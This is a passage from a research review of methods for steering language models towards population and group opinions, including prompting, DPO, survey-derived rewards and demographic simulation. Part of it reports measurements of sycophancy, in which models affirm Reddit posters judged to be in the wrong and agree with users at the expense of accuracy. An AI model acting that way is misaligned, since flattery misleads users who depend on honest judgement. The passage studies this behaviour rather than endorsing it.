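|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 29.1% | 29.1% | 0 |
| Label in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% | 12 |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 16 |

The label moved the models about two points towards the right group, compared with nearly 13 for DPO. The comparison is uneven because DPO learned from 13,500 to 28,170 pairs per group and Zhao and colleagues treat the label as a minimum. But the label's small effect still matters, because a developer with no data about the population has only the label to use.

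The label did change other behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. They asked the models factual questions, some with a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to a correct answer. They also gave the models 200 Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and measured how far the models took the poster's side. None of these inputs revealed the user's group.

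Naming a group changed the results on these tests without bringing the models' opinions much closer to the group's. Some measures often rose while others fell. For example, a model might affirm the user more but hedge less. In 16 of the 52 combinations of model and group, the average over seven measures barely moved even though at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation. A prompt-difference reward includes all of these effects, so raising $w$ to strengthen a two-point change in opinion would also amplify the side effects, though Zhao and colleagues did not test amplification.

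Training on a group's opinions had side effects too. After DPO, three of the four models affirmed Reddit posters more when trained on Democrats' answers, and all four affirmed them less when trained on Republicans' answers. Zhao and colleagues point out that this may not be flattery, because a model that has learned a group's views about family obligations will judge a family quarrel differently. DPO also improved the match for every group but widened the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups.

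### When training removes the other view

A prompt can also fail because training has weakened the model's response to it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement and tracked whether they could still take the other side when told to. It covered six dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, one for each side.

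The models, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, could answer from either side before this training. With ordinary fine-tuning, they soon gave the trained side's answer to nearly every new question that named no perspective, as intended. But they also became steadily worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side, including on topics absent from the training data. DPO and RLHF had the same effect, and it was stronger when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker. The ability to answer from the other side lasted longer in free-form answers, but it declined there too.

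A further test measured whether the models could recognise which of the two answers expressed a given view. This ability fell at a similar rate, and when a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to recognise the right answer to that question.

Amplification could strengthen a weak response to the description, but only if the model still responds to it at all. Suppose one-sided training leaves a model with a 1% chance of giving the collectivist answer, and an instruction to be collectivist raises this to 5%. Plain prompting then fails 95% of the time, but the log-ratio still favors the collectivist answer, and the formula raises its probability to 22% at $w = 2$ and 59% at $w = 3$. If the instruction leaves the probability at 1%, the log-ratio is zero and changing $w$ has no effect. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether amplification would help, and the loss of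 recognition suggests that at least some of their later models had little response left to amplify.

The second construction would probably be affected too, because it relies on a prompted judge to recognise which answer expresses a view. A judge with the same one-sided training could choose the wrong answer for anyone on the other side.

Recognition was easy to restore. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models that could barely follow instructions to take the other side and fine-tuned them on questions about which answer matched which view. Both recognition and instruction-following rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the format. If the result holds more widely, a developer could train a model once to recognise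 many perspectives, which would be much less work than training a reward for each.

The training in this study was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models learn from a mixture of goals. The study shows how steerability can disappear, but it doesn't measure how much any current assistant has lost.

### Survey answers in the prompt

A list of what people have said describes them better than a label does. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) compared such a list with a trained alternative. In the trained method, one network summarises a person's survey answers in 32 numbers, and another turns those numbers into a vector that is added to the internal activations of a frozen Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompting baseline put the same answers in the prompt as statements, about 130 for each WVS respondent. Both methods then predicted that person's answers to other questions.

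VISTA was 2.6 points more accurate on American and British respondents to the WVS. On the questions that divided people most, it led by only 0.3 points, effectively a tie. The two methods also tied on PrimeX, a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world. VISTA's only large win, by almost ten points, was on simulated people who differed in how much they liked spicy and vegetarian food.

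A control experiment helps explain the WVS result. When the researchers substituted another respondent's data, VISTA and the ordinary prompt lost about the same amount of accuracy, so VISTA must have kept most of its 2.6-point lead even with the wrong person's answers. That lead probably comes from what VISTA learned from nearly 4,000 respondents about how people in general answer these questions. On this survey, the ordinary prompt used the individual's answers about as well as VISTA did.

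Plain prompting did worse when the model had to write an opinion in its own words. On PrimeX, prompts that included a person's beliefs about the world led the model to recite them in 77.6% of its texts, whether or not they were relevant. With VISTA, 0.9% of texts did so, which is close to the rate in human writing. If the model already overuses a description at $w = 1$, amplifying the prompt with a larger $w$ will probably make the recitation worse.

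VISTA's texts also matched people's survey answers more often than the prompting baselines' texts did, by about three to four points. Most of that lead did not come from using respondents' own profiles. Replacing the average profile with the respondent's own raised VISTA's accuracy by only 1.2 points overall, and lowered it by 2.1 points on questions where the respondent agreed with the majority. Another language model judged which side each text took.

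VISTA can also choose which questions to ask. On the WVS, it stopped after an average of eight of the 131 questions and achieved about 94% of the improvement that all of a person's answers would have given. Xu and colleagues tested this only for multiple-choice answers, and the networks first had to learn from thousands of other respondents.

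## Can a population's survey answers define the reward?

If pollsters have already asked a population a question, a developer can use the survey answers instead of relying on what the model associates with the group. A simple formula turns the share of people who gave each answer into a reward.

### A reward that reproduces the shares

Let $s(y)$ be the share of the population that gives answer $y$, and $p(y)$ the model's probability of giving it. The reward has the same form as in the introduction's example about car-free streets:

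$$r(y) = \log \frac{s(y)}{p(y)}$$

At $w = 1$, tilting multiplies each $p(y)$ by $e^{r(y)} = s(y)/p(y)$, so $p(y)$ cancels and leaves $s(y)$. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% to three possible answers, tilting changes them to the population's shares of 45%, 35% and 20%.

| Answer | Reward | w = 0 (model) | w = 0.5 | w = 1 (population) | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
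| First | −0.69 | 90% | 73% | 45% | 6% |
| Second | 1.48 | 8% | 19% | 35% | 41% |
| Third | 2.30 | 2% | 7% | 20% | 53% |

The third answer has the highest reward because the model gives it only a tenth as often as the population does. At $w = 2$ the guidance overcorrects, and the population's least popular answer becomes the most common output. The guidance weight is a matter of judgement for most rewards, but here only $w = 1$ reproduces the population's shares.

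*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) showed that maximising a reward with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution. The survey reward is derived in reverse, by starting from the target distribution and solving for the reward.

To match the population's shares, the decoder also has to choose at random. Greedy decoding at $w = 1$ always gives the first answer, because 45% is the largest share. Best-of-K favors the third answer more as K grows, giving it 15% of the time at K = 8 and 87% at K = 100. Picking one of the K samples with probability proportional to $s/p$ approaches the population's shares as K grows. The Metropolis-Hastings decoder from Wang and colleagues would also suit this reward.

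Reward-guided decoding is unnecessary for a multiple-choice question, because a program could draw answers from the survey table without using the model. The reward is more useful when the model writes free text about a surveyed question. A classifier would decide which answer a text supports, and all texts supporting the same answer would get the same reward. As *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out, responses with equal rewards get the same probability multiplier, so their relative probabilities don't change. The decoder would therefore change how often the texts support each answer, but not the mix of arguments for that answer.

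A token-level decoder would need the classifier to predict the answer from unfinished text. The factor in the exact token rule would then be

$$\sum_a P(a \mid \text{text so far})\,\frac{s(a)}{p(a)}$$

If an opening leads to each of the two answers half the time, the factor is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.375, or about 2.4.

No published decoder appears to use this reward, so its practical performance is unknown. Errors in either number would carry over to the output. A sample of 100 texts from the model above has a 13% chance of including none that support the third answer, which would leave that answer's reward undefined. A survey share of 20% measured on 100 respondents has a margin of error of about eight points.

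No reward can raise the probability of an answer that the model never gives, and a standard measure of distance can make such an omission look small. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal, is only 10%, even though the model leaves out the view of one person in ten.

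### Which model output should the survey be compared with?

The larger limitation is that the shares exist only for questions pollsters have asked. The World Values Survey has a few hundred questions, whereas users ask a chatbot about almost anything. A new question requires a prediction of $s$, which could come from the model itself.

Researchers can read a model's opinions from the next-token probabilities of the option letters, from its answers to repeated prompts, or from the percentages it writes when asked how a group would answer. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these as interchangeable. In the survey reward, $p$ must describe what the decoder would sample, while the prediction of $s$ can come from whichever output is closest to the population's answers.

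Language models usually predict survey results most accurately when asked to state the percentage of people who would choose each answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses these stated percentages because earlier work found them more accurate than next-token probabilities, which tend to concentrate on a few answers. They also did better than asking a model to write 30 sample answers in a row. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when researchers prompted them for individual answers and counted the results. Models trained on behavioural data tended to be more accurate when prompted for individual answers. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated percentages.

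The distribution a language model states can differ greatly from the distribution of its answers to repeated requests. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared stated distributions over travel destinations with repeated requests to name one destination. A single stated distribution covered 34 or 35 destinations and was about as varied as 16 to 19 equally likely choices. The answers to the repeated requests were concentrated on very few destinations.

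Next-token probabilities have another weakness, since the order of the options can affect them. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) samples open-ended responses for this reason.

### What models state and what they answer

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measures how well the percentages that models state, and their next-token probabilities, match World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions. Three models were prompted to answer as a typical respondent from each place. The alignment score depends on how much probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the survey answers, and how far. On a four-point scale, moving 30% of the probability by one step lowers the score from 1 to 0.9.

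| Model | Score: next-token | Score: stated | Different top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 39.5% |

The stated percentages match better for every model, but their top answer differs from the model's greedy-decoding answer on an average of 37% of questions. Neither top answer is clearly better. The next-token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.81 on a measure of closeness to the population's most common answer, and the stated percentages scored 0.77 to 0.81.

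The advantage of the stated percentages is that their spread is closer to that of people's answers. On a scale from 0, where all the probability is on one answer, to 1, where it is spread evenly, people's answers averaged 0.77. When the prompt didn't name a country, the stated percentages averaged 0.83 to 0.87, while the next-token probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51.

An even split of probability across the possible answers can score well, although it uses no information about the country. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo's stated percentages among all 66 places, with a score of 0.888. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly, so an even split would have scored 0.863. For the United States, the even split scored 0.800 and OLMo scored 0.892. Scores of 0.84 to 0.88 are therefore less impressive than they look, and comparisons between countries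 need an even split as a baseline.

Liu and colleagues propose a mixture of the two distributions:

$$\text{mix} = a \times \text{next-token} + (1 - a) \times \text{stated}$$

They fit $a$ by minimising the distance from the stated percentages plus a penalty that applies whenever the mixture's top answer differs from the next-token top answer and grows with the size of the gap. They choose the penalty's strength separately for each model, using real survey answers.

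Suppose the model's stated shares in the first example are 38%, 40% and 22%. With $a = 0.4$, the mixture is 59%, 27% and 14%. The first answer again has the largest share, but the total variation distance from the population rises from 7% to 14%.

The experiments show a similar trade-off. They cover six models, three datasets, and groups ranging from American Democrats to the populations of 26 countries. The distance given below for next-token probabilities is calculated from the published scores.

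| Distribution | Same top answer as next-token | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% (by definition) | 50.7% |
| Stated | 71.6% | 28.8% |
| Mixture | 95.6% | 33.8% |

The mixture is five points less accurate but 24 points more consistent. Liu and colleagues weight the two measures equally in a single score, and the mixture scores highest. Whether equal weighting makes sense depends on the purpose. Consistency is useful for predicting what an unmodified model will answer, but it measures agreement with the model, not with the population.

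Mixing calculates a distribution but leaves the model's output unchanged, so it is not reward-guided decoding. A decoder could use the stated percentages as $s$ and the next-token probabilities as $p$. At $w = 1$, its answers would follow the stated percentages. In these experiments, that would reduce the average distance from 50.7% to 28.8%, so more than a quarter of the answers would still be wrong. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models to sample from their stated distributions.

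Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler way to spread out a model's answers, and it needs no survey. At a temperature of 2, the example's probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% become 69%, 21% and 10%. Raising the temperature helped in Liu and colleagues' tests, and for a few combinations of model and dataset it did about as well as the mixture. But it can't change the ranking of answers from most to least likely, so it can't help when the model favours the wrong one.

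### Predicting the shares from smaller groups

Another way to estimate $s$ is to simulate groups within a population separately. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this without learning from any survey answers. The method always uses age and gender, and a language model picks which of education, religion and ethnicity are also relevant to each question and country. The method then forms every combination of these traits and removes the implausible ones, which leaves about 32 groups per question and country.

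A language model then writes a persona for each group and several perspectives that its members might hold. For each perspective, the opinion model's next-token probabilities give a distribution over the answers. The method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions from 131 countries. The figures below are Jensen-Shannon distances from the real answers on 1,191 questions that none of the methods had trained on. A distance of zero is a perfect match.

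| Method | Trained on survey shares | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country named in the prompt | No | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | No | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Demographic Pluralism | No | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |
| Fine-tuning (Cao and colleagues) | Yes | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |

Modular Pluralism combines models trained on texts from different communities. Demographic Pluralism's distances were 8.4% to 26.4% smaller than Modular Pluralism's on the full set of questions and on a subset about health and the environment. On all four models, Demographic Pluralism also beat Prompts to Proxies, which uses survey answers to weight a pool of simulated respondents.

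Demographic Pluralism beat fine-tuning on three of the four models, but the best result in the table is fine-tuned Mistral's 0.217. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning did much worse than naming the country, which suggests the training went wrong there. So the table doesn't show that survey data are unnecessary. A developer who has such data and can tune the model properly may do better with them.

Much of the benefit comes from writing several perspectives per group. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, using several perspectives instead of one cut the distance from 0.314 to 0.211 for countries and from 0.381 to 0.267 for the groups within them. The group-level improvement matters because errors in different groups can cancel out in a national average.

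Still, some of the gain may come from a flatter distribution. The opinion models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which heavily favours the top answer, and averaging many such predictions spreads the probability out. Wu and colleagues found that multiple perspectives usually worked less well without the demographic groups, so spread is not the whole explanation. But the main comparison lacks two good baselines, stated percentages and an even split.

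Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, even though the method is meant to reproduce population shares. Wu and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for larger groups, so equal weights reduced the influence of the worst predictions. Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how the method divides people into groups. If it split one group into two with the same views, those views would count twice.

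Demographic Pluralism predicts a distribution but doesn't steer any text towards it, so it isn't reward-guided decoding either. A decoder could use its prediction as $s$ for a question that no survey covers. The personas and perspectives come from a language model, so any stereotypes in them would pass into the reward.

### Choosing the response closest to a target

A survey can also describe what a group values, for example how much importance it gives to care or to authority. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use such profiles to choose between responses. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, has a language model rate all candidate responses on one attribute at a time. The prompt defines the attribute and includes five similar examples with their ratings, and the model must write its reasoning before each score. The method then picks the response whose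 scores are closest to the target profile in Euclidean distance.

Suppose the target is 1 for care and 0.5 for authority. A response that scores 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.22 away from the target, while one that scores 1 on both is 0.5 away. The method picks the first response, although the second scores higher on each attribute. Any weighted sum of the rewards with positive weights would pick the second.

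Adams and colleagues tested this on moral questions with six attributes and on HelpSteer2, which has five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. The table shows how often each method picked the response closest to the target according to human ratings. Random choice picks it about 50% of the time.

| Language model and test | Target described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
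| Llama 3B, moral questions | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 70B, moral questions | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3B, HelpSteer2 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 70B, HelpSteer2 | 57.2 | 68.4 |

Comparative regression is consistently better than putting the target in the prompt, but only the 70B model on HelpSteer2 is far above chance. In the tests that isolated them, the examples and the side-by-side rating each added at most about two points.

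The scores don't depend on the target population, so once a model has rated the responses, choosing among them for another population takes only a distance calculation. The researchers evaluated 117,649 targets on the moral questions this way. The ratings are slow because each attribute needs its own long prompt.

As tested, the method selects from existing responses and ignores the base model's probabilities, so it isn't reward-guided decoding. If the base model wrote the candidates, the method would become best-of-K with the negative distance as the reward, but it would still aim at one profile rather than a spread of views. If half of a population wanted an authority score of 0 and half wanted 1, the method would aim for the average of 0.5 and select a response that suits neither half.

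*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) steers a model with a few examples of the desired behaviour, and its evaluation includes the answer distributions of American demographic groups. The method estimates how one training step on the examples would change the model's internal activations, then makes that change without updating the weights. Like VISTA, it works inside the model and doesn't use a reward to choose text.

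### Matching single questions but not the links between them

People's answers to different questions are correlated. Someone's view of religion, for example, helps predict their view of divorce. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether steered models reproduce these correlations. They simulated ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives, with two versions of the small model Phi-3. One had the group's name in its prompt, and the other, OpinionGPT, used adapters trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. Each version answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times per group.

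OpinionGPT matched the answers to individual questions better for eight of the ten groups. To measure the links between questions, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each question and calculated how strongly every pair of questions was correlated across the ten groups. They then compared these correlations with those in the real survey. In the table, 1 means the two patterns of correlations are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

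| Source of the answers | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Group named in the prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Half of the real respondents, compared with the other half | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT did better than the prompted model on single questions but worse on the links between questions, although its correlations were somewhat closer to the real ones in size. Both were far from the human data. The study covers one small model, and each correlation is based on only ten averages from overlapping groups.

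This test uses only group averages, so it measures links between groups rather than links among one person's answers. A model that matched every group's shares exactly would get a perfect score, so the poor results show that the models' errors on single questions were still large enough to hide how the groups differ.

A decoder with the survey reward could pass this test and still simulate people with combinations of views that nobody in the population holds. Suppose half of a population supports only a tax rise and the other half supports only spending cuts. If the decoder draws each answer independently, it gets both shares right, but a quarter of its simulated people support both policies. The same problem could make a chatbot contradict itself within a conversation.

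The reward could instead use the share of people who give each combination of answers. But ten questions with four options each have more than a million combinations, far more than the number of respondents in a national survey. It is simpler to draw one respondent at random for each conversation and follow that person's answers. Over many conversations, this reproduces the share of people who give each answer in the survey and the links between answers to different questions. For any question outside the survey, the model would have to predict what that respondent would have said.
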